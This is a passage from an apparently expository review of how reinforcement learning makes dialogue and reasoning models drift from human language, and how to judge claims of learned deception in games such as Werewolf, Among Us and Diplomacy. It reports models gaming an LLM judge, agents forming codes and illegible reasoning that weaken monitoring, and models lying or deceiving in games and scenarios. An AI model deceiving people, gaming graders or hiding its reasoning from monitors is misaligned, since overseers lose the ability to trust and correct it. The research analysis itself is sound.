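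The smallest model, trained at ten times the standard learning rate, leaked fragments of the code into its prose in 91.6% of its turns. It began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate", compared with 17.5% for the same model at three times the standard rate. Its average score with two new buyers was still slightly higher than the untrained model's, so a researcher who looked only at scores would have missed the problem. The 31-billion-parameter model at three times the standard rate stayed readable, though 30.3% of its turns opened with the same three words.

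All the runs had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, and distance from the starting model did not track these failures. The 31-billion-parameter model moved furthest of the triple-rate models, with a KL of 0.437, and passed all four checks that Tabacof and Joglekar had planned in advance. The small model that leaked code had a KL of 0.313 and failed three. KL adds up every change in probability, whether it leads to a better opening offer or a stray bracket. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures could easily shift, but this pair is enough to show that a lower KL doesn't mean cleaner English.

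A model can also change how it uses words without becoming harder to understand. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to describe pictures to a partner who sees the same few pictures repeatedly. In simulated games, the model drafted four descriptions each time. Training then favoured the shortest description that led a listener model to the right picture over drafts that were longer or failed. This method, preference training on pairs of messages, is closely related to reinforcement learning.

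With human partners and ordinary photos, the model's messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. By the fourth time a picture came up, people responded 52% faster. Training for success alone made messages 7% longer over a game, and training for brevity alone made them less successful. People understood the shorthand because they learned after each guess which picture the speaker had meant, so they could connect each shorter phrase to an earlier one. By contrast, the listener that understood "Mike has a hat" had learned its meaning during training, which no human partner could observe.

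Agents can also develop unreadable codes without any training, so an unreadable message doesn't prove that reinforcement learning on the game caused the drift. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured such codes with *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict (a perplexity of 320 corresponds to choosing among 320 equally likely tokens at each step). For messages between GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 agents, the average rose from 320 to 1,700 when the agents had a tight character limit and could discuss their earlier rounds. Perplexity alone can't distinguish a code from terse notes, because it was measured with GPT-2, a 2019 model that assigns low probability to any unfamiliar abbreviation. But the agents could also form and understand combinations that had never come up before, which suggests a system with rules. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need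 Readable Language* (2026) prompted models to rewrite texts in a mixture of symbols, abbreviations and several languages that models can decode but that isn't meant to be readable by humans.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and training often rewards only the result. The model is the reader of its own reasoning, and each update changes both how it writes and how it reads. This resembles the jointly trained pair in the signalling game, but there is even less pressure for words to keep their ordinary meanings, because nobody else has to understand them.

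In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) compared reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems with supervised training on worked solutions. They trained each of three models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, five times with each method. To measure readability, they cut off the trained model's written reasoning at ten points, hid the question, and had three other models guess which answer the trained model would give. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer itself was wrong.

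Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of two of the models, Llama and Gemma, harder to follow. The area between the two readability curves was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and +0.02 for Qwen, where negative values mean that reinforcement learning produced the less readable text. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same result. In one sample, a Llama model treated the price of grooming a dog as the price of the dog, which looks like drift in meaning within a fairly ordinary sentence.

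Sullivan and Koller think drift appears when a model has to discover a new way of solving a task. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. The explanation is reasonable, but results from three small models on one dataset can't establish it, and the models differ in other ways.

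They also had copies from the other training runs read each model's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than copies trained on worked solutions. As with the Hanabi agents, separate runs of the same training had produced different conventions. So a model from one run may be a poor choice for monitoring the reasoning of a model from another.

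The paper's broadest claim is a theorem that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. It depends on how the paper defines drift:

drift(π) = E[ KL(P ‖ π) ]

The theorem measures drift as a divergence between P, the distribution of human reasoning and answers, and π, the model. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything a person might write. The best possible policy never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite even if its reasoning is perfect English. The paper acknowledges that the divergence can come from the answers alone, but replies that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that reasons just as they do and then answers correctly must be using the words differently. That is fair for such problems, but it doesn't show that readable reasoning has to lower reward on other problems. The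 theorem also concerns only the best possible policy, which real training may never get near. In the translation game, the rewards that protected English improved the final score.

The same paper reviews some evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance in larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples first, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for mixing made it more readable but less accurate. (Mixing languages may not count as drift, since bilingual people do it too.) The evaluation organisation METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. A 2025 study by Jose found illegible passages in the reasoning of several frontier models, and removing these passages hurt performance considerably. This shows that the passages were useful, but not that they had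 a meaning another reader could recover.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, in the sense that the written reasoning tracks the computation behind the answer more closely. The gains depend heavily on the mix of training data, and training with longer contexts may reduce them even when it raises performance. This property is different from readability, since a clear explanation can misstate how the model reached its answer, while one full of private shorthand can follow the computation closely.

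## Training methods that hold dialogue to human language

Methods for keeping a trained speaker close to human language differ in how much they let the reward change. A KL penalty allows any word to change but penalizes divergence from a reference model. Other methods keep training the model on examples of good messages. The strictest methods use the reward only to train the choice of what to say and leave the wording unchanged.

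### What a KL penalty charges for

Dialogue models drift quickly when trained without a KL penalty. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), such models moved away from their original language model early in training and continued to diverge. The Among Us agents of Sarkar and colleagues ended up producing random tokens when the penalty was too weak.

The penalty charges for improbability and nothing else. Take a weight of 0.04, a reward of 1 for winning, and three habits that a Werewolf player might learn:

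- The player always sends the same 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the starting model. The divergence is 20 × log 1000, or about 138, so the penalty is 5.5, more than any win is worth.
- The player always sends one bland sentence that the starting model would send one time in fifty. The divergence is log 50, or 3.9, and the penalty is 0.16.
- The player always accuses Fay, where the starting model would name each of five players equally often. The divergence is log 5, or 1.6, and the penalty is 0.06, whether or not Fay is a Werewolf.

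So this penalty rules out the gibberish but does little to deter the stock phrase, and it doesn't depend on whether the accusation is true. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty for even the gibberish is only 0.14. A much larger weight would deter the stock phrase, but if the starting model had a Seer announce her inspection one time in fifty, that weight would deter her just as much from learning to announce it every time.

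*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by replacing the fixed anchor with one that adapts to the trained model's output. The reference model minimally corrects what the trained model writes, so the constraint tightens when the output degrades and relaxes when it improves. On dialogue and programming tasks, models trained this way earned substantially higher rewards and stayed coherent, even though they ended up far from the reference model. This method probably doesn't prevent bland sentences either, because they need no correction.

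Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a more general objection. The starting model only predicts what a trusted person would do. Where it is uncertain, it has to assign some probability to things that person would never do, and a capable agent can do those things while incurring little penalty. The researchers prove that the penalty stops being reliable for sufficiently advanced agents. Current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but the researchers also trained a language model and found signs that the problem matters in practice.

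### Mixing in human text

A second approach keeps training the model on human text while it learns from the game. Lewis and colleagues alternated the two kinds of update. Other researchers add them together:

L = L_game + α · L_human

L is the total loss. L_game falls as the agents do better at the task, L_human falls as the model gives human sentences a higher probability, and α sets the balance between the two. Unlike a KL penalty, L_human doesn't depend on the model's messages in the game. It keeps training the model on human sentences.

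*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Lee and colleagues' game of translating French into German through English. With α at 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 BLEU points, but the English drifted. Setting α to 1 or 5 stopped the drift but reduced the German gain to about 11.7 and 9.0 points, respectively.

A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that the English of agents trained on the mixed loss held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. Raising α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. The researchers compared the directions in which the two halves of the loss pushed the French-to-English agent, and found that they were unrelated early on but began to oppose each other at the point of collapse.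 This conflict probably arose because the human text came from transcribed talks while the game used photo captions, which have different vocabulary. The experiment doesn't show how the conflict causes drift. A Werewolf agent that practises on general web text could have the same problem.

### Teachers and students

*Seeded iterated learning*, the method that the first of these papers introduced, needs no human text after the start. It repeats five steps:

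1. Copy the current model, the *student*, to make a *teacher*.
2. Train the teacher and its partner on the game's reward for a limited number of updates.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many situations, choosing its most probable word each time.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of updates.
5. Train the student's partner to understand the student, whose wording stays fixed.

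The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with limited practice picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated quirks, so the student should fail to pick up many of the oddities the teacher developed. Lu and colleagues found some evidence for this. After most rounds, a separate language model gave the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's. In a smaller game with an artificial language, they had the student copy the teacher's full set of probabilities, which passes on far more detail. Long imitation then damaged the language, as the theory predicts.

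In the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English score. The English score dropped sharply when the researchers switched back to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, so the method has to keep running. Imitation made the messages more probable as English, but they matched the photos no better.

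The student gradually drifts away from human text and assigns human translations a lower probability than a model trained on the mixed loss does. The supervised variant in the second paper therefore trains the teacher on the mixed loss, while the student still only imitates the teacher. This avoided the late collapse and produced the best English score of the methods compared, with a similar German score. Mixing human sentences into the teacher's examples was less stable and worked less well.

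Translation is a cooperative task in which a vague message lowers everyone's reward, so these experiments provide little evidence about silence or stock phrases. If a teacher model in Werewolf always said "we should all be careful," its student would easily learn to repeat the phrase exactly.

### Judging each move

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try a different way to discourage stock phrases, scoring individual decisions instead of whole games. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters on a nine-player version of Werewolf, with three Werewolves and a Witch who can save or poison players.

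Training began with imitation of seventeen experienced players, who supplied 331 games along with their reasoning for each speech, vote and night action. The training data also included explanations of the game's jargon (a "goldwater" is a player the Seer has cleared) and strategy guides, with advice on how a Werewolf can impersonate the Seer.

The model then played in random roles alongside GPT-4o, Claude, other fine-tuned models and an agent that used reinforcement learning for its decisions. The researchers sorted the model's decisions into desirable and unacceptable ones. They used fixed rules for votes and night actions, so poisoning a Werewolf was desirable and splitting the village's vote was unacceptable. They marked a speech as unacceptable if the other players then voted out the speaker. They also used GPT-4o to check whether speeches contradicted themselves or the facts of the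 game. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) then made the desirable decisions more likely and the unacceptable ones less likely. KTO doesn't need to compare two answers to the same situation, which a live game rarely provides.

The 72-billion-parameter model won an average of 61% of its games in a tournament, compared with 54.6% for the same model after imitation alone. It won 12 of 20 games against teams of experienced human players, too few games to distinguish the result from an even match. In games that mixed people and AI systems, the human players judged who was human. They were right about the trained model 48.9% of the time, the imitation-only model 53.0%, and GPT-4o 76.6%. Most of the resemblance to people therefore came from imitation.

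When the researchers labelled every decision in a won game as desirable and every decision in a lost game as unacceptable, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, below the 49.6% it reached with imitation alone. Labelling individual steps raised the average to 54.5%. Training against varied opponents also helped. A model that collected its examples only from games against its own imitation-trained version won 44% of its games against GPT-4o, while one that played the full pool of opponents won 63%.

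The rule for speeches penalises a speech that gets its speaker voted out, so a player who says nothing of interest and attracts no votes avoids the penalty. The fact check can catch a false statement about last night's death, but not an empty reply such as "I agree", which makes no factual claim about the game.

### Judges that models learn to please

A language model could grade messages on whether they are natural or informative. But because the grader is fixed, it also introduces a new weakness: the speaker can learn to write messages that score well without being either.

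Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) show how badly this can go in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write the next line of everyday two-person conversations. Another copy of the same model judged each attempt against what the person had really said, giving up to 2 points in total for how similar the meaning was and how much of the information it included. They had dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because even a much stronger judge agreed poorly with human ratings on them.

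The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for a model that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned in writing first. The average log-probability that the models assigned to the real human replies fell from −3.6 to −4.4 for the direct model and −10.2 for the reasoning model. In a blind test, annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones. The untrained model won 36.5% of its comparisons, and the two judge-trained models won none.

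The replies had become long, repetitive and over-agreeable. They restated details, asked needless questions, copied recent turns, and sometimes offered several alternative replies in brackets. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the models found others. All the tricks were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge than the one they were developed for. Training against Claude would have been too expensive, so the comparison doesn't show how well Claude would resist tricks learned by a model trained against it.

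Training directly on the human replies worked much better. Ordinary supervised training won 47.3% of the comparisons. A version that also rewarded written reasoning whenever it made the real reply more probable won 49.8%, which means its replies were about as good as the human ones. That version used no KL penalty, and heavier penalties made its training collapse.

A judge that only blocks bad turns, like the filter Jiang and colleagues used in Werewolf, should be harder to exploit in this way, because making an acceptable turn longer or more polite doesn't increase the reward. The model can still learn to write only the minimum needed to pass the filter.

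### Rewarding the plan and leaving the words alone

In all the methods so far, the reward can still change any of the speaker's words. A stricter design splits the speaker into two parts. Reinforcement learning trains one part to decide what to say, and the other part, trained only on human text, puts it into words. The Craigslist bargaining system used a simple version of this design, with hand-written labels for the dialogue acts.

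Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, had a network learn the labels instead, for the task of dividing books, hats and balls. The network assigned each message in the human dialogues one of 50 codes. It was trained to make the codes predict how the conversation would continue and what deal it would reach, but not the words of the message itself. "I need the hat and the books" and "you can have the balls" can therefore share a code, because they propose the same division. A second network learned to turn a code into a sentence. It wasn't given the items' values to the agent, so anything strategic had to pass through the code. A third network chose the code, and reinforcement learning changed only that network.

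They tested the agents in 1,415 conversations with people, who rated their partner's language from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Word by word: score | Word by word: language | With codes: score | With codes: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| With reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| With rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 | 7.45 | 3.55 |

Human partners scored 6.64 and received a language rating of 3.85. The agents with codes did better in every comparison, but reinforcement learning lowered their language rating by 0.08, at least as much as it lowered the other agent's. The codes more clearly helped reduce repetition. An agent that trained all its parameters on reward, with human text mixed in, repeated a message in 12% of its conversations, compared with 1% for the agent that learned only to choose codes.

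Yarats and Lewis found that agents using rollouts still said something like "okay deal" and then described a different deal, as the earlier Facebook negotiator had. These replies use ordinary English words, so fixing the wording can't prevent them.

Cicero, which Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, applies the same division on a larger scale. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves at the same time, and no promise is binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022) trained its language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on 12.9 million messages from human games. Each message came with an *intent*, a set of moves for the speaker and the listener that matched its content. During play, a planner supplied the intent and the language model put it into words.

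The planner has a KL penalty of its own, on moves:

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π gives a probability to each possible move, u is the expected value of playing that way, and τ is a model of what a human would play after the same conversation. The planner assumes that every player is maximising U. It learned the value of each position through self-play with a related penalty, without any simulated conversation. The game's reward therefore never changed the language model, so the model could not drift in the way that jointly trained negotiators do.

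Intents made the messages more sensible. Experts judged 93% of them consistent with the planned moves, compared with 83% when the model was given the board but no intent. Mistakes were still common enough to need several filters. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Such filters tend to block detailed plans and accept messages like "ok", which rarely contain an error, and Bakhtin and colleagues had to design the set carefully to avoid this. Another filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's prospects, for example by revealing an attack to its victim.

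Cicero played 40 online games against people who had not been told that one player was an AI, and averaged a score of 25.8% to their 12.4%. These scores don't show that talking helped it win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. Depending on the setting, they sent normal messages, only the content about moves, or random messages from old human games. The best setting gained 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. In about two dozen games with people, Cicero won nearly every time, but it was less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was an AI.

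Words clearly mattered more for the Werewolf agents of Xu and colleagues, whose win rate as villagers fell from 30% to 6% when they had to stay silent in discussions. Their design also leaves the language model unchanged, but it has no fixed list of intents. The language model sorts the information it has received into facts, likely truths and likely lies, and infers each player's role. It then drafts three speeches, one after another, and the small trained network picks one.

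For comparison, the researchers built an agent in the style of Cicero, with 13 fixed actions such as "claim to be the Seer". It did worse in their tournament, partly because the actions were too coarse. A Werewolf whose teammate is accused might defend him, change the subject or join the accusation, and none of the 13 actions reliably produced any of these responses.

Having the trained network, rather than the language model, pick among the language model's drafts raised the win rate from 23% to 30% as villagers and from 61% to 70% as Werewolves. In games with six people, the agent did about as well as a human in the same seat. Its faults came from the language model. A Werewolf sometimes revealed its role, or claimed to be the Doctor one day and said the next day that it knew nothing about the night. The network can avoid a bad draft only if one of the other two is better. Lazaridou and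 colleagues found the same limit when reranking captions.

### Lies learned from reward and lies copied from people

Training a model to stay close to human text also teaches it to lie the way humans do, which makes it harder to tell whether a false claim comes from the reward or from the examples.

At the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, two lies that win equally often keep the relative probability they had in the starting model. If a false claim to be the Seer was 50 times as likely as an equally successful lie that no human player has tried, it is still 50 times as likely after training, whatever the penalty's weight. The kind of lie a model tells is therefore poor evidence of what the reward taught it. A change in how often it lies, compared with the starting model in the same situations, is better evidence.

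The model used for comparison also matters. Ye and colleagues trained their Werewolf model on advice about impersonating the Seer and had it imitate people who were lying for their team before it learned from its own games. Comparing the final model with the original Qwen would credit the later training with lies the model had learned earlier. The researchers compared the final model with the imitation-only model, with GPT-4o playing the village. Against the final model's Werewolves, the village abstained from more votes and its Witch poisoned more innocent players. The later training probably improved concealment, but it also trained votes and night kills, which could have confused the village even if the lies were no better.

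When an agent chooses among drafts written by a language model, researchers can measure how much the reward favors bluffing. In one of Xu and colleagues' games, a Werewolf who spoke last claimed to be the Seer because nobody else had, and accused an innocent player. The language model wrote that bluff, and the reward could only affect whether the agent used it. If one draft in three is a bluff, a network with no preference picks it a third of the time, so any excess measures the reward's effect. Researchers can't use this design to learn whether reward would lead a model to a lie that the language model never drafts.

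Cicero has the opposite bias. Bakhtin and colleagues labeled its training messages with intents using a model trained only on conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth about their moves. During play, Cicero bases its messages on the moves it currently plans. Its creators describe it as largely honest, but they designed it to be, so its honesty doesn't show that players have nothing to gain from lying in Diplomacy. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a commitment as broken if a promised move is missing from the final orders, and they acknowledge that this includes players who changed their minds. Because Cicero recalculates its plan after every message, it can break a promise in this sense even if it planned to keep the promise when it sent the message.

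## How these failures distort findings about learned deception

Researchers often look for deception in game dialogue by counting false statements in transcripts. Degenerate play distorts these counts in both directions. They include many false statements that are not lies but result from a model's poor memory or drifting vocabulary. They also miss deception by omission, since a model that has learned to keep quiet can mislead the other players without saying anything false.

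### What a claim of learned deception has to show

*Learned deception* is a tendency, produced or strengthened by training, to send messages that induce false beliefs in others because this serves the sender's goal. Anyone who claims to have found it needs evidence of four things:

- The message was misleading. It was false, or it invited a false conclusion, and the sender had the information to know better.
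- The message moved somebody's beliefs away from the truth.
- The false belief served the sender's goal, and the model sends fewer such messages where they would not help.
- Training increased the behaviour, compared with the same model in the same situations beforehand.

Suppose a model playing a Werewolf named Fay claims to be the Seer, and the Villagers shift their suspicion from Fay to Ana and vote Ana out. Suppose also that the model makes this claim in 40% of its games as a Werewolf, up from 10% before training, and almost never as a Villager. Together, these results would be strong evidence of learned deception. Without the 10% figure, Fay's claim would still be a lie, but we couldn't conclude that the game had taught the model to tell it.

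Published definitions of deception differ mainly over the sender's goal. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it aims to cause them. *AI Deception* (2025), a separate survey with the same main title, also leaves intentions aside and defines deception by whether a signal leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the sender. Under the stricter formal check in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), a speaker deceives a target with a claim only if the claim is false, the target believes it, the speaker does not, and the speaker intends to influence the target's decision.

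The definition of deception makes no difference to someone who loses money to a bluffing poker program. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) grants this, but treats the claim that deception explains why a model chose its behaviour as separate and stronger. That claim depends on what the model would do in other circumstances. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a stick insect's body is highly adapted to cause false beliefs in observers but is a poor example of strategic deception. A stock phrase that happened to fool a frozen partner may be closer to the insect's body than to a lie. The same paper also notes that it is unclear whether a model role-playing a deceptive character is deceiving strategically. The rules of Werewolf assign such characters, so even an untrained model can be expected to lie.

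Models can deceive often even before they are trained on a game. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent has information about a deadly room that the other agents lack. When off-the-shelf models played the informed agent, the rate of deceptive behaviour ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. If a researcher trained one of those last three on the game and then found it deceiving in every run, the result would not be evidence that training caused the deception. Because the rate was already 100%, this measure also couldn't detect any strengthening of the tendency.

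Frequent deception may achieve little. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of all runs, and in 81% of runs where the informed agent disclosed what it knew. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found something similar in bidding contests, where agents deceived by default. In the single-turn version, explicit permission to deceive raised the density of GPT-5's deception from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve win rates. Counting deceptive messages therefore doesn't show whether anyone believed them or whether they helped.

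### The agent that asked for worthless books

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their Facebook negotiators had "learnt to deceive" without anybody designing them to. They reported numerous conversations in which an agent showed interest in an item worthless to it and later conceded the item as if compromising.

Their example is a conversation between a person and the agent that used both reinforcement learning and rollouts. The pool held four books, two hats and one ball. To the agent, each hat was worth 5 points and everything else was worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point, and each hat and the ball were worth 2. The agent offered the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball wouldn't give them anything. The agent replied that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points and the person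 6.

The best argument that the feigning is strategic comes from the game's rules. Every type of item is worth something to at least one player, so an item worthless to the agent must have value to its partner. By demanding books it doesn't value, the agent gains something it can later concede without losing points. A method that searches for high-scoring messages could plausibly discover this tactic. Lewis and colleagues also observe that the people in the training data were generally honest, so imitation alone should rarely produce deceptive messages, but a search for reward might.

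However, the opening message was only a proposal. It made no claim about what the books were worth, though it may have suggested that the agent wanted them. The agent's next message was accurate, since it did need the hats and nothing else. The only statement that contradicts the listed values came from the person, who stood to gain 2 points from the ball. (They may have meant that the ball wasn't enough.)

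There is also no sign that a false belief changed the outcome. Lewis and colleagues did not ask the person what the agent seemed to want. The final division gave the two players 16 points between them, the most possible from this pool. The person's 6 points also matched the average in negotiations between people. If the agent had asked for just the hats in its first message, the person might have accepted at once.

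A simpler explanation for the demand is that it did not lower the agent's score. The agent scores 10 with or without the books, so a policy that just asks for a lot will often ask for worthless items too. It could have learned this habit from people. When the supervised model negotiated with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages were exact copies of messages in the human data, and many people presumably open by asking for most of the pool. Training against the frozen partner could also have reinforced the habit. That partner compromised too easily, so a large demand followed by a smaller one would have worked well on it, just as repeated demands did.

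Even the agent's choice of this opening is weak evidence of its preferences, because it rated each candidate message on only five simulated conversations. Suppose asking for the hats alone and asking for nearly everything each led to a 10-point deal 80% of the time, and to nothing otherwise. The average of five simulations would then have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so chance would decide which opening looked better.

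The evidence is weakest on whether training caused the behaviour. Lewis and colleagues don't report how many cases they found or give a figure for the supervised model. Since rollouts leave the model unchanged, even a genuine feint by this agent might have come from planning during the conversation rather than from training. The researchers had four agents, which covered every combination of reinforcement learning and rollouts. They could have counted how often each one demanded a worthless item and later conceded it, in games with the same item values, to see whether the supervised agent did this about as often as the others. The agents may well have learned to feign interest, but one ambiguous conversation and an unstated number of others can't establish that they did.

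### False evidence from honest players

In Among Us, crewmates benefit when everyone learns who the impostor is. But the crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained often made up evidence against the real impostor, saying whatever would convince enough of the others to vote correctly.

In one sample discussion, Yellow has found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green then talks about a body in room (1,0) and says that Red killed Blue, but Blue is alive and speaks next. Red is the impostor, and the group votes Red out.

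Whether Green deceived anyone depends on which claim a researcher checks. Green's message supported the true belief that Red was the impostor, so it did not deceive anyone on that point. Its claim that Red killed Blue was false, but Blue can hardly have believed it.

The mistake also looks too clumsy for a lie. In four of the six published samples, a crewmate suggests or states that somebody killed a player who is in fact still taking part in the discussion. A speaker trying to invent convincing evidence would choose a victim who couldn't contradict it. It seems more likely that the model had learned a useful sentence pattern, in which one player killed another, and often filled in the wrong names. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the unsupported statements come from the poor recall of small models or would persist in larger ones. Before training, the model already invented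 a wider context for the game, so some of its falsehoods did not come from the reward. (Six chosen samples can't show how common the mistake was.)

The speaking reward did not discourage inaccurate details, because their accuracy did not affect the reward. A larger model with a good memory would have the same incentive to invent evidence, and might do so convincingly. That would be learned deception about the evidence, even though the conclusion was true.

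These crewmates make it hard to tell from a count of impostors' false statements whether hiding a role makes impostors lie. If impostors say something false in 40 of every 100 messages and crewmates do so in 35, at most a small part of the impostors' falsehoods can be due to their role.

The impostors' own training offers better evidence, because their reversed speaking reward came close to directly rewarding them for creating false beliefs. But untrained impostors facing strong crewmates also blamed other players and copied the crewmates' way of talking, though to a lesser extent than trained impostors. Sarkar and colleagues think language models do this because they pick up patterns from the text they have just read. Training probably strengthened the behaviour, though the researchers describe the difference without giving rates.

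### Winners compared with losers

Jiang and colleagues, who had one model play every role in Werewolf, reported how often players behaved in certain ways, depending on whether they survived to the end:

| Behaviour | Surviving players | Eliminated players |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves conceal their identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolves manipulate votes | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolves support each other | 41% | 32% |
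| Villagers protect players with special roles | 32% | 14% |
| Villagers recognise deception | 51% | 34% |

The 59% and 35% figures both describe the trained model. They compare players who did well with players who did badly, not the model before and after training. Jiang and colleagues write that the model increasingly concealed its identity, but they give no figure for the untrained model.

The same two percentages could appear if training had no effect on concealment. If half of all Werewolves survive, the overall rate of concealment is 47%, halfway between 59% and 35%. Werewolves that conceal their identity then survive 63% of the time, and the others 39%. An untrained model that concealed its identity in 47% of cases, with the same chances of survival, would produce the same row in the table.

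The percentages may have another bias, depending on what they count. Jiang and colleagues describe them as shares of "interactions". If an interaction means one player's whole game, survivors have more days to show any behaviour. Suppose every Werewolf has a 20% chance of concealing its identity each day, and concealment has no effect on survival. After two days, 36% will have done it at least once, and after four days 59% will have. These invented numbers are very close to the reported ones, even though concealment helps no one in this example. If an interaction means a single turn, this problem mostly disappears.

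The example messages include plain lies, such as a Werewolf's claim to be the last remaining Seer. But the model had first imitated the games of human experts, who also lie in Werewolf, so it could have learned to make that claim before it received any reward for winning.

Jiang and colleagues also report that the Werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model. This suggests that the training as a whole made the Werewolves better players, but it doesn't show that better lying was the reason. The training included imitation and the GPT-5 filter against garbled speeches, so the Werewolves may have attracted less suspicion just by speaking coherently. They may also have voted better.

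The table is consistent with concealment helping Werewolves survive, and the win rates are consistent with training helping them win. To connect the two, a researcher would need the concealment rates of the untrained model and the model trained only by imitation, playing the same roles against the same opponents.

### Votes that move without a measured lie

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of training more directly. They trained a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a player who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's team wins. During the discussion, the Minion chose a target other than the Werewolf. The reward was higher when the other players voted for that target and lower when they voted for the Werewolf. The researchers let the Minion choose because an assigned target might not be a plausible suspect.

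The table gives the changes between the first and the last 20 training steps:

| Model | Votes for chosen target | Votes kept off the Werewolf | Werewolf-team wins | Message length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7% | +36.5% | +48.0% | Moderately longer |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8% | +12.2% | +16.5% | Much longer |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8% | +3.4% | +5.8% | Little change |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2% | +3.4% | +6.1% | Longer |
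| Qwen3-4B | +2.1% | +3.3% | +4.1% | Little change |

All five models improved, but only two improved by much. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-7B, votes for the chosen target rose by 16.5%, 7.0%, 26.3% and 10.9%, so the ranking of the models could easily change with more runs. Messages grew longer in all four runs, which may have helped that model persuade others. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-14B also wrote more and gained little.

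Unlike the Facebook and Werewolf results, this experiment compares early and late training on a measure tied to the speaker's goal. The Minion also knows who the Werewolf is, so any argument it makes that someone else is the Werewolf must be misleading. The stronger models therefore probably learned something that can fairly be called deception.

Deception by the Minion remains an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not count false statements. A Minion can also move votes by proposing that everyone vote together, by repeating a name, or by sounding confident. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't identify how the influence works, and that the Minion may be exploiting the quirks of particular models. A player can also change their vote to follow the majority without changing their beliefs.

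A Minion could also learn to target whoever the others already suspect, and its success rate would rise even if its words had no effect. The number of votes kept off the Werewolf rose too, which is harder to explain this way. A separate experiment on approving teams in Avalon rules out this explanation, because the other players voted once without the trained agent's message and again after reading it. The share of votes in the desired direction still rose with training. But an agent can honestly argue for a good team, so this result shows that the agent influenced votes, not necessarily through deception.

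### Fewer lies, or fewer claims

So far the risk has been to find learned deception where there may be none. Anyone who counts lies can also miss it.

Take a Werewolf agent with invented figures. Before training, it makes 60 checkable claims in every 100 messages, and 30 of them are lies. After training, it makes 15 checkable claims, and 10 are lies. The rest of its messages are remarks such as "I agree". Two measures of its honesty now disagree:

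lies per message = claims per message × lies per claim

before training: 0.30 = 0.60 × 0.50

after training: 0.10 = 0.15 × 0.67

The share of the agent's claims that are lies has risen from 50% to 67%, so a listener has more reason than before to doubt any specific claim it makes. Lies per message have nevertheless fallen by two thirds, which could be mistaken for a great improvement.

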